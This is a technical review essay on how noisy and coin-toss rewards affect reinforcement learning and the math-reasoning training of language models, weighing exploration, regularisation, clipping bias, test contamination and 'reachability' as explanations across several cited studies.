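Researchers usually attribute gains from noisy rewards to either exploration or regularisation. In the first explanation, the noise leads the agent to try actions it would otherwise neglect, as Wang and colleagues conjectured for their corrected rewards. In the second, the noise keeps the networks from fitting their training signal too closely. Theory strongly supports using random rewards for exploration, but only in methods that differ in important ways from training with a noisy sensor. There is hardly any direct evidence that noisy rewards regularise learning.

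### Local optima

An agent learns only about the actions it tries, so it can settle on a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, illustrate this with a version of the MountainCar task. A car in a valley earns 1 point for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and loses points for the force it uses. Until it first reaches the top, pushing only loses points, so an agent that follows its rewards learns to push less and ends up standing still.

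The usual remedy is to make the actions more random. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) names two common ways: ε-greedy exploration, which picks a random action with a small probability ε, and an entropy bonus like the one in SAC. But random pushes largely cancel out, and the car needs a long series of coordinated ones.

### How a random reward changes behaviour

Suppose a Q-learning agent values action A at 0.50, which is correct, and action B at 0.45, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. After each trial it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed reward. On one trial, an error of −1 changes A's reward from 0.5 to −0.5, and A's estimate falls to 0.40. The agent now takes B, which may lead to states it has never seen. Its next updates come from those states, so a single error can change the rest of the run.

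The same mechanism can do harm. If A was the better action, the agent may never correct its low estimate, because it has stopped trying A. An estimate that is too high does less lasting damage, because the agent keeps taking the action and corrects the estimate.

The errors do not build up forever. With a learning rate α and noise of standard deviation σ, the estimate for an action that the agent keeps taking ends up fluctuating with a standard deviation of

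$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}},$$

which is 0.23σ for α = 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would often reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by 0.05, but hardly ever if they differ by 1.

In PPO, the noise reaches the policy through the advantages. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a weight of 0.95 per step for later differences, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues, it gives each advantage an error with a standard deviation of

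$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-(0.99\times 0.95)^2}}\approx 2.9\,\sigma .$$

When noise raises the reward for an action, training makes that action more probable. If the true rewards are nearly all zero, the policy changes mostly in response to noise, so it drifts at random. (In language models, PPO's clipping rule can give this drift a direction, which is a separate effect.) Many PPO implementations also rescale each batch of advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so even very small noise can have a large effect in a batch without any real reward.

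### Random Reward Perturbation

Ma and colleagues turn this drift into an exploration strategy, Random Reward Perturbation (RRP). It adds Gaussian noise to every reward early in training and reduces the standard deviation in a straight line to zero:

$$\sigma(t)=\sigma_0\,\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac{t}{\lambda T}\Big\},$$

where T is the length of training and λ the fraction of it that has noise. By default σ₀ is 1 and λ is 0.3, so the standard deviation is 0.5 after 15% of training and zero after 30%. For the remaining 70%, the agent learns from the true reward. RRP is therefore not a test of noise that lasts throughout training, as it did in the half-cheetah experiment of Gu and colleagues.

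PPO and SAC need different ways of adding noise because SAC reuses old data. In PPO, the program adds noise at the current level when it collects a reward. In SAC, it draws the noise at full strength and stores it beside the true reward in the replay pool. It then scales the noise down to the current level whenever it samples that step for an update. Once the noisy phase ends, SAC therefore trains on the true rewards even for old steps, whereas an ordinary sensor error would stay in the pool.

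The paper's SAC formula probably contains a mistake. It takes the maximum of zero and the scaled noise, instead of the maximum of zero and the scale. As printed, the formula removes every negative error during the noisy phase, so the noise would raise the average reward. After that phase, the errors that were originally negative would return as positive ones and grow. If the program followed the printed formula, the SAC results would not be about zero-mean noise.

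### Gaps in the proof

Ma and colleagues also present a proof that RRP widens exploration. Its first lemma concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, each based on a small batch of examples. The lemma compares one step on correct labels with one step on labels that contain Gaussian noise. Averaged over the noise, both steps give the same mean output, but the step on noisy labels spreads the outputs for different inputs further apart.

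This conclusion is right, but the paper overstates the size of the effect. If every example in a batch has the same influence, the extra variance is proportional to α²σ²/B, where B is the batch size, because independent errors partly cancel. The paper's formula has α²σ²B instead, which is about 65,000 times too large for the SAC batches of 256. Ma and colleagues also say that the extra variance accumulates over successive steps. It does at first, but it should then level off, as in the Q-learning example, because each update also pulls the estimate back towards the true average.

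Two theorems then link more varied outputs to more varied trajectories, one for DQN and one for an actor-critic method related to PPO. In the DQN theorem, noise spreads out the Q-values, which makes the policy more varied, which in turn makes the trajectories more varied. The step from Q-values to policy does not hold in general. In a state with two actions, for example, raising both Q-values by 10 can increase the spread across states but does not affect the choice between the actions. Noise can even make actions less random. The theorem assumes a softmax policy, which converts Q-values into probabilities. If two actions have equal values, this policy picks each half the time. If noise creates a gap of 1 between the values, the probabilities become 73% and 27%.

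The last step relies on a second lemma, about rules that map each state to the next one. According to the lemma, if one rule has a larger output variance than another, its trajectories also vary more. The proof gives all trajectories the same starting state, but a deterministic rule then produces identical trajectories, so their variance is zero under both rules. The lemma can also fail when the starting states differ, because a rule could have a large output variance from scattering states far from the starting states, yet send every state near them to a single point.

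Even a correct proof would show only that behaviour becomes more varied, not that the return goes up. A robot that falls over in many different ways has varied trajectories but a low return.

### Results with RRP

The experiments are more impressive than the proof. Ma and colleagues ran nine tasks with walking robots, a robot arm and a robot hand. They tried each task with a dense reward, which reflects progress at every step, and a sparse reward, which is 1 when the robot meets the goal and 0 otherwise. They trained each method with five seeds and ran 100 tests of the final models.

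The table shows three of the nine tasks. It also includes two methods that give the agent a bonus for exploring. Random Network Distillation (RND) rewards states for which a second network makes poor predictions, and ExploRS combines a novelty bonus with a learned reward.

| Task and reward | PPO | PPO with RRP | SAC | SAC with RRP | RND | ExploRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, sparse | 22.4 | 101.4 | 4.8 | 124.0 | 115.9 | 120.6 |
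| Half-cheetah, dense | 297.7 | 487.3 | 291.4 | 583.3 | 329.1 | 402.0 |
| Arm pushes block, sparse | 0.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 41.3 | 78.0 |
| Arm pushes block, dense | 12.4 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Hand turns block, sparse | 0.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
| Hand turns block, dense | 64.6 | 82.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 88.4 | 89.2 |

RRP improved on plain PPO and plain SAC in all 36 comparisons. On the half-cheetah with dense rewards, the setting closest to the earlier experiments, it raised PPO's score by 64% and doubled SAC's. The structured methods usually learned faster, and ExploRS finished above both RRP agents in 12 of the 18 combinations of task and reward. But the structured methods need extra networks or calculations, while RRP needs only a random number per step.

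In MountainCar, plain SAC and NoisyNet (the method from *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, which adds noise to the network's parameters) both settled on using no force. SAC with RRP explored more of the valley and found the goal, which fits the exploration account well. However, NoisyNet scored 12 or less on all nine sparse tasks. This is puzzling because one would expect parameter noise to help too if random changes to the policy were enough.

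Ma and colleagues also tried initial noise variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and noisy phases lasting 10%, 30% and 50% of training. Of the 144 results at settings other than the default, 140 still beat the plain algorithm, so the gains do not depend on one particular setting. Lengthening the noisy phase did not consistently help. For PPO with sparse rewards, a longer phase helped the arm push a block (28, 40 and 53 points, from shortest phase to longest), but the half-cheetah did best with the shortest phase (122, 101 and 103).

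Chance does not plausibly explain 36 gains out of 36, but the comparison may still have been unfair. The default variance was the best of the three in 21 of 36 cases, compared with the 12 expected if all three were equally good. It may be close to a real optimum, or Ma and colleagues may have chosen it on these same tasks. The settings they list for PPO include no entropy bonus, and a small one might have helped the plain agent as well. The error margins don't help in judging whether the comparison was fair, because many are exactly 0.00, which is hard to believe for repeated tests of several trained agents, and four in the tables of settings are infinite.

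An earlier paper, *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (Aenugu, 2020), found much less benefit. It gave PPO a random bonus of up to 0.1 on about half of all steps, which beat ordinary PPO in 23 of 47 Atari games. With a second algorithm, ACKTR, random bonuses helped in 16 of 33 games. The combined total is 39 of 80, about what chance would give. In simulated control, PPO with random bonuses did better on HalfCheetah and Hopper but not on Walker, with five seeds each. The bonuses were never negative, so they also added a small average reward for every step survived.

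### Random rewards that provably help

In bandits, there is a proof that random rewards can produce efficient exploration. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, study an agent that keeps its true rewards and mixes made-up ones into them before every choice. For an arm that it has pulled s times, with rewards between 0 and 1 that sum to V, the agent tosses a fair coin $as$ times and counts the heads, U. It then pulls the arm with the highest

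$$\hat\mu=\frac{V+U}{(a+1)\,s}.$$

The number *a* sets the amount of noise. The coin tosses pull every estimate towards one half, but if each arm's record reflects its true mean, they leave the order of the arms unchanged on average.

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and arm B with probability 0.5. By bad luck, A has rewarded the agent only once in 4 pulls, an average of 0.25, while B has done so 10 times in 20, an average of 0.50. An agent that always pulls the arm with the higher average will keep pulling B as long as B's average stays above 0.25, so it will probably never learn that A is better.

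With a = 3, the agent adds 12 coin tosses to A's record and 60 to B's. A's estimate averages 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and B's averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A's estimate is the higher one in about 30% of rounds, so the agent soon tries A again and the record improves. The exploration fades by itself as evidence accumulates. If A really were bad and had paid 100 times in 400 pulls, against 200 in 400 for B, its estimate would be higher only about once in 40,000 rounds.

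Kveton and colleagues prove that for any a above 2, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, which is close to the best possible. In tests with ten arms and 10,000 rounds, a = 1.1 was competitive with Thompson sampling. In one type of bandit, regret with a = 0.5 grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so too little noise left some agents stuck on inferior arms.

In perturbed-history exploration, the agent redraws the noise every round, which gives a neglected arm another chance to be chosen. A noisy sensor's error enters the record once and stays there, so the estimate for a neglected arm never changes. *Perturbed-History Exploration in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2019) also redraws the noise each round, for arms that share features.

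### Noise that lasts for an episode

Problems with many steps are harder, because a useful discovery may require a long sequence of unrewarded actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a boat that starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid. At each step it moves down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure or a bomb, and the boat can open it only by going right every time, with a small penalty for each move.

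An agent that picks directions at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N per episode, so it needs about a million episodes on average for N = 20 and about 10¹⁵ for N = 50. An agent can instead guess before each episode whether the chest holds treasure, and act on that guess until the episode ends. In about half of the episodes, it then takes the most direct route it knows to the chest. Osband and colleagues show that this agent learns the best policy within 2N episodes on average, or 40 for N = 20.

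Their algorithm, randomised least-squares value iteration, produces such guesses by adding noise to rewards. Before each episode, it adds fresh Gaussian noise to every stored reward, fits a value function to the noisy data and follows it for the whole episode. If the noise has variance v, the estimate for an action tried n times has an error variance of about v/n. With v = 1, the standard deviation of the error is 1 after one trial and 0.1 after a hundred, so the agent is mainly optimistic or pessimistic about actions it has rarely tried. The fitting procedure passes this optimism back to earlier states, which is why the agent will make a long detour to reach a state it knows little about.

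The timing of the noise is essential because an agent that drew a new guess about the chest at every step would head right after one draw and turn back after the next. Each fit of the value function works through the planning horizon in several passes, and Osband and colleagues keep the same noise in all of them for the same reason. If each pass used new noise, optimistic and pessimistic errors about the same state would partly cancel. For example, the average of 25 independent errors has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single error.

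This method also has guarantees for problems with a limited number of states and actions. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014), an earlier paper on the method, gives an example in which random actions lead to regret that grows exponentially with the number of states. Osband and colleagues prove that the method's average regret over a range of problems has a bound that does not grow exponentially, and *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves such a bound for the worst case.

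RRP lies between noise per step and noise per episode. It draws new noise at every step, but PPO's policy stays fixed while it collects the next batch, so any change the noise causes in the policy lasts at least that long. That could make RRP more effective than random actions. But within a batch, the errors for similar states and actions largely cancel, and nothing makes the remaining error larger where the agent knows less. Actions the agent has never tried get noise only through the network's generalisation. Ma and colleagues accept that RRP struggles when rewards are extremely sparse or the task is very long.

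### Telling the policy about its random reward

Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought noise that lasts longer than a step to large neural networks. Their method, RLE, adds a random reward that depends on the state:

$$F(s,z)=\phi(s)\cdot z .$$

Here φ(s) is a list of features that a network computes from the state, and z is a random vector. The agent keeps the same z for up to a whole episode, so the random reward favours the same regions during that time. The policy and the value function also receive z as an input, because otherwise the same state would seem to give different rewards for no reason. The policy can then learn one behaviour for each z, which makes the random reward more like a temporary goal than an error.

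In a maze of four rooms with no reward, PPO stayed mostly in the first room while RLE visited all four. With a reward of 1 in the far corner, RLE averaged 0.6 over five seeds and PPO scored 0. On Atari, RLE had a higher average than PPO in at least 40 of 57 games, but in Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for difficult exploration, it scored 79 points to PPO's 2,077. The Atari gains may not come entirely from the random rewards, because RLE also used a higher learning rate and a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99.

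When Mahankali and colleagues withheld z from the networks, RLE's score fell in Venture, a game with sparse rewards. They also gave PPO white noise, drawn anew at every step, and this noisy PPO did worse than RLE in most of nine simulated control tasks. They conclude that white noise does not explain RLE's success. But they did not compare noisy PPO with plain PPO, so we can't tell whether the white noise was harmful, useless or slightly helpful. The result also does not contradict the RRP results, because the noise differed in size from RRP's and did not fade during training.

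### What label noise does to a network

The regularisation account starts from supervised learning, where noisy labels can improve a network under some conditions. A model with two parameters shows how. It predicts the product uv, and the correct label is 1. Each step of SGD uses a label with fresh noise, 1 + ε, so the error is r = uv − 1 − ε and the updates are

$$u \leftarrow u-\alpha r v,\qquad v \leftarrow v-\alpha r u .$$

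Squaring and subtracting gives an exact result:

$$u^2-v^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha^2r^2)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

Without noise, the error soon reaches zero and the parameters stop wherever they are, for example at u = 2 and v = 0.5. With noise, the error does not stay at zero, and the difference between u² and v² shrinks until both parameters hover around 1. Both solutions predict the correct label, but the second is flatter, so small changes in the parameters affect the prediction less. The squared sensitivity, u² + v², is 4.25 at the first solution and 2 at the second.

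Label noise also acts approximately like a penalty on this sensitivity in larger networks that fit their training data, when training uses squared error and small steps. Flat solutions often do better on new data, but not always. Here, for example, both solutions make the same prediction.

Value networks in reinforcement learning also train on squared errors, and reward noise becomes noise in their labels. But several conditions of the theory fail:

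- The labels move. They include the network's own estimates of later states, and the states in the data change with the policy, so the network seldom settles at a perfect fit.
- The noise is not always fresh. SAC and PPO both use the same noisy reward more than once, so the network can learn the error like any other wrong label.
- The labels are noisy even with accurate rewards, because actions are random and returns vary. A little extra noise may add nothing useful.

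Regularisation is also unlikely to explain gains from very small noise, because it acts very slowly in the two-parameter model. Noise of 0.1 per step, as in Gu and colleagues' half-cheetah experiment, gives PPO's value labels an error of about 0.29. With that error and the learning rate of 0.0003 that Ma and colleagues used, the model would need about 90 million updates to halve the difference between u² and v². Real networks differ too much from the model for this number to predict how long they would take.

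Regularisation also has less to improve when the agent is tested in the same simulator it was trained in. It normally narrows the gap between performance on training data and on new data, and here both come from the same source. It could still help by keeping a network from fitting its first few batches too closely and then struggling to adapt.

Direct evidence is scarce. The simulated swimmer that did better with noisy feedback may be one case, but the experiment did not test whether regularisation was the cause. Mahankali and colleagues believe their random rewards act as regularisation late in training, but did not test this separately. In one of their tasks, balancing a pole on a cart, PPO's performance collapsed halfway through training while RLE's stayed high. Regularisation could explain this, but RLE also had a lower learning rate in that task, which might have prevented the collapse.

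### Experiments that could separate the two

The two explanations lead to different predictions, at least roughly.

| Experiment | If noise helps through exploration | If noise helps through regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the clean-trained agent an entropy bonus that makes its actions equally random | The gap should shrink | Much of the gap should remain |
| Add noise only early in training | Most of the gain should remain | The gain should shrink after the noise stops |
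| Add noise only late in training | There should be little gain | There should be some gain |
| Train both agents on the same fixed set of recorded data | There should be no gain | The gain should remain |

RRP resembles the second experiment, and its gains lasted after the noise stopped, which favours exploration. However, the comparison is incomplete without a matching run with late noise. The entropy test cannot settle the question alone because an entropy bonus can also regularise learning. It would still be worth doing first, since it takes little compute and the PPO agents of Gu and colleagues had no entropy bonus.

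A stronger test would separate the agent that collects the data from the agent that learns from it. SAC allows this because it can learn from another agent's experience. One SAC agent would train on noisy rewards in the usual way, and a second would learn from the same states and actions with the true rewards. If the second agent also beat an ordinary clean-trained agent, the noise must have led to better data. In the reverse arrangement, the second agent would learn with noisy rewards from a clean-trained agent's data, so any gain would have to come from the noise in its updates. Learning from another agent's data can itself lower performance, so each arrangement would need a control in which both agents use clean rewards.

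## Why can rewards that carry no information still improve an agent?

Most of the noisy rewards discussed so far still contained part of the true reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported the 21.4-point gain on MATH-500 mentioned earlier after training a model with rewards decided by coin toss. These rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the gain must come from something else in the training process, though researchers still disagree about what. A similar effect occurs when agents learn from a fixed set of recorded data, where the explanation is clearer.

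### Training on coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in separate runs. The model wrote 16 responses to each training problem, and a rule gave each response a reward of 1 or 0. The runs differed only in this rule. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. The table shows the gain after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Which responses earn a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, points |
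|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match that answer, using only problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put a final answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues suggest that the incorrect labels still carry some information, because many of them are close to the right answer and a response can match a label only if it gives a readable final answer. A coin toss carries no information about the response. Coin-toss rewards took longer to work than the other rewards, but randomly rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, only about one in 63 groups of 16 responses contains any reward, and the other groups leave the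 model unchanged.

The effect depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every reward except the random one. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse with spurious rewards, and the OLMo models made significant gains only with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi list two other studies whose rewards were, on average, as uninformative as a coin toss. One used programming tasks and the other trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and neither found any learning.

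### Why a coin toss should do nothing

GRPO makes rewarded responses more probable and unrewarded ones less probable. When rewards are random and most of the model's answers are right, most of the responses in both groups are right, so rewarding mostly right answers doesn't by itself explain why random rewards help.

Let $g_i$ be the change in the parameters that would make response $i$ more probable, and $A_i$ its advantage. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and with a coin toss every response has the same chance of a high one, so each $A_i$ averages zero. The toss also does not depend on the response. Leaving clipping aside, the average update is therefore

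$$\mathbb{E}[A_i\,g_i]=\mathbb{E}[A_i]\,\mathbb{E}[g_i]=0 .$$

This is the case J = 0 from the theory, in which a single run can still drift by chance.

Drift can raise the average score even when the updates are unbiased. Suppose a model uses a good method with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and training adds a random amount to $x$ with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. If the model starts at 13.5%, the average over many runs rises to about 30%, because a run can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5. If it starts at 65%, the average falls to about 57%. Drift could therefore plausibly explain gains in a model that rarely uses the good method, but it doesn't explain consistent gains well in a model that already uses it most of the time.

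### How clipping could break the symmetry

Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO. In their setup, the model writes 1,024 responses and then goes through eight updates, each based on 128 of them. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the responses. The objective for that token is

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

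In the first of the eight updates, ρ is 1 for every token and clipping has no effect. Later on, the outcome depends on how far the token's probability has moved:

| Ratio ρ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Pushes up | None | Up |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Pushes up | Pushes down | Zero |
| Above 1.2 | None | Pushes down | Down |

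Clipping thus pulls tokens back towards their earlier probability from both sides. But very common tokens, those with a probability above 0.833, cannot cross the upper limit because it is above 1. At 0.85, for example, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02, so the token can only cross the lower one and get pushed back up. A token at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross both. On average, clipping should therefore make common tokens more common, whatever the reward.

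Whether this helps depends on what the model commonly does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code and makes up the output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training on random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the increase in code use alone would have raised the score to about 59.5%, a rise equal to roughly half of the observed gain.

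Other experiments by Shao and colleagues suggest that the habit of writing code helps cause the gains. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, while the same sentence cut the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B-SFT already wrote code in 98% of its responses, but it did worse when it used code than when it didn't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped gaining from the format reward when responses with Python were excluded from that reward. But under the same restriction, rewarding answers that matched incorrect labels still improved its MATH-500 score as much as before, so code cannot be the only useful habit. Rewarding the model only for not repeating itself also helped.

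The evidence that clipping amplifies the habit is weaker. With clipping, random rewards raised both the model's use of code and its score. Shao and colleagues then removed clipping in three ways and found no reliable gain. Two of these changed the batch sizes so that the model was updated only once per batch, which also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third switched clipping off in the training code, and its runs varied wildly, with some reaching high scores. The argument also has a gap, because clipping acts on tokens and not on habits. If a single token decided between code and prose with a probability of 0.65, its upper limit would be 0.78, which training could easily reach, so it is unclear why clipping would favour that token.

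Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of their paper. In the February 2026 revision, they attribute the gains to clipping bias and add that random rewards can produce large gains without a genuine improvement in capability.

### Is the clipping effect large enough?

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the random-reward training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with nearly the same settings and got almost the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

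They conclude that clipping cannot provide a useful signal because they calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this does not quite follow. When rewards are coin tosses, the ordinary part averages zero, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates, whereas a constant bias grows in proportion to the number. A bias 17 times smaller would match it after about 17² ≈ 290 updates, and 300 steps of eight updates make 2,400. Clipping may still be negligible, since the real ratio could be far above 17 and the corrections need not all point the same way. The repeated runs are a better argument than this calculation, which does not settle the question alone.

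The two groups may disagree partly because they used different prompts. Chen and colleagues used the default prompt of a different software package, and this model's score is extremely sensitive to the prompt.

In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy, the randomness of the model's responses, fell with clipping and rose without it. They explain the rise with a model that chooses between two options. Without clipping, random updates lower this two-option model's entropy on average if the probabilities are fairly even, but raise it if one option has a probability above 0.824. A trained language model gives most of the tokens it generates a very high probability, so it resembles the second case.

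Chen and colleagues argue that whether random rewards help depends on how strong the model is relative to the training problems. Lower entropy makes a model more consistent, which helps if it is usually right, but they reject a direct causal link between lower entropy and the gains. Accuracy also improved in runs where entropy rose, and in another run the model settled on low-entropy responses without becoming more accurate.

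Their argument for this concerns groups of $G$ responses, $n$ of which are right. A correct reward gives the right responses a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$, before the division by the standard deviation. With coin tosses, the average loss compared with this ideal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G},$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows beyond half the group. For 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are right and 1.75 if fourteen are. But the loss is exactly as large as the ideal advantage, so what remains is zero on average for any $n$. A strong model loses less only because a correct reward would have given it less. The variance of the loss also shrinks, which could explain why strong models have steadier learning curves. It does not explain why they would improve.

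R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, but its training collapsed at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, from past rounds of the American competition AIME, its accuracy rose and fell without a clear trend. So random rewards can help models outside the Qwen family and can fail to help Qwen models. The distilled Llama model writes very long responses, and it may have improved simply by learning to finish more of them within the limit of 8,192 tokens.

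### Memorised test problems

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
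| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the same fragments, often without having seen what the question was, while Llama answered 2.4%. This is very strong evidence that the problems were in Qwen's training data. It also fits Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, where random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 problems, but the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, though.

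Contamination alone does not explain why the model had to be trained before it could use what it remembered, so the account needs a second mechanism. Wu and colleagues propose clipping. They argue that if the tokens of a memorised solution have high probabilities, clipping reinforces them, and the model only needs to learn the answer format to retrieve the rest. On new arithmetic problems, they argue, typical token probabilities are nearer 0.5, so updates can reach both the lower limit of 0.4 and the upper limit of 0.6, and random updates do not improve the model. The doubts about the size of the clipping effect apply to this explanation too.

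To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 more. Because the answers have many decimals, the correct reward gave partial credit for coming close. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on expressions with five steps and even smaller gains on those with ten, while rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

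This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence for contamination, because the new problems are also of a different kind from those in MATH-500. Changing the method can help little with long decimal calculations, but it may make a competition problem easy.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the network. They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text a high probability. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the problem, rose. In Llama, both rose. They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this reproduced. The reproduced share stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped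 sharply at layer 21. They interpret this to mean that the middle layers trigger the recall of a stored answer and later layers adapt to it. They also report that strengthening or weakening certain neurons in this part of the network raises or lowers performance on contaminated tests.

This study uses a weak test for memorised problems. Yan and colleagues treat a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A problem that the model solved because it switched to code would also count as leaked, so the layers they found might carry out either process.

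MinervaMath also fits poorly with the contamination account. Yan and colleagues chose it along with MATH-500 because they showed the largest changes under spurious rewards. But in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen reproduced almost none of MinervaMath. The model could have stored answers without the exact wording of the problems, but the simplest explanation is that something besides memorised text contributed to the changes.

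The results with R1-Distill-Llama-8B do not refute contamination either, although Chen and colleagues present them that way. They report contamination on MATH-500 in both the base model and the model that supplied its training outputs. The failure of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful evidence because it suggests that contamination alone is not enough to explain the gains.

### What the model can already reach

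Experiments on generated problems avoid the issue of leaked tests. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo-2-7B, whose developers have published saved versions from all stages of its training. The developers first pre-trained the model on 3.9 trillion tokens, mostly from the web, then trained it more briefly on selected high-quality and task-focused data, a stage called mid-training. Mao and colleagues trained versions from both stages for 500 steps each on generated arithmetic word problems, with correct or random rewards.

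| Version of OLMo-2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | Not stated | +26.8 |

Random rewards can produce large gains on problems that the model cannot have memorised. Mao and colleagues explain this with "reachability", their term for the best average performance that a model can reach through training with a given budget and set of methods. Late in pre-training, the model has the knowledge to solve the problems but needs correct rewards to learn to use it. After a little mid-training, the model is close enough to using this knowledge that random updates can get it to do so.

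But the gains are very uneven. In the last row, the model started at 13.5%, and four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, about where they began. Of the twelve mid-training versions tested, only three gained more than 10 points on average, and one lost 11.8. This looks much more like drift than steady amplification of a habit. Because the model started so low, a few lucky runs are enough to produce a large average gain.

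Mao and colleagues also tested whether the difference comes from the responses or from the model that learns from them. They took one version of the model from the end of pre-training and one from early mid-training, had each write a set of responses, and assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained each version on each set, with 16 runs per combination.

| Responses written by | Learner | Start | Average gain | Best final score |
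|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training version | Pre-training version | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pre-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training version | Pre-training version | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training version | Mid-training version | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from either set. Both learners saw the same responses with the same rewards, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward cannot explain the difference, although the theory of Chen and colleagues says it should. The first comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the run that reached 80% accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained only 0.4 on average. The comparison using the mid-training version's responses depends less on one run.

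One experiment used strings of random tokens as the training problems. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the score of a later mid-training version of the model rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither prompt contained a real problem, so the instruction must have mattered. It presumably made the model produce reasoning that random updates could improve or worsen.

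Reachability describes these results but doesn't fully explain them, because it doesn't specify which change in the model brings out the ability that was within reach. Mao and colleagues allow that the change may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of choosing the next token.

The accounts are largely compatible. Pre-training supplies abilities, habits and sometimes the answers, and random updates can make the model use them more. It is still unclear why this happened so consistently in the original Qwen experiments. Drift should not favour a habit that the model already shows 65% of the time, and clipping may be too weak to do so.

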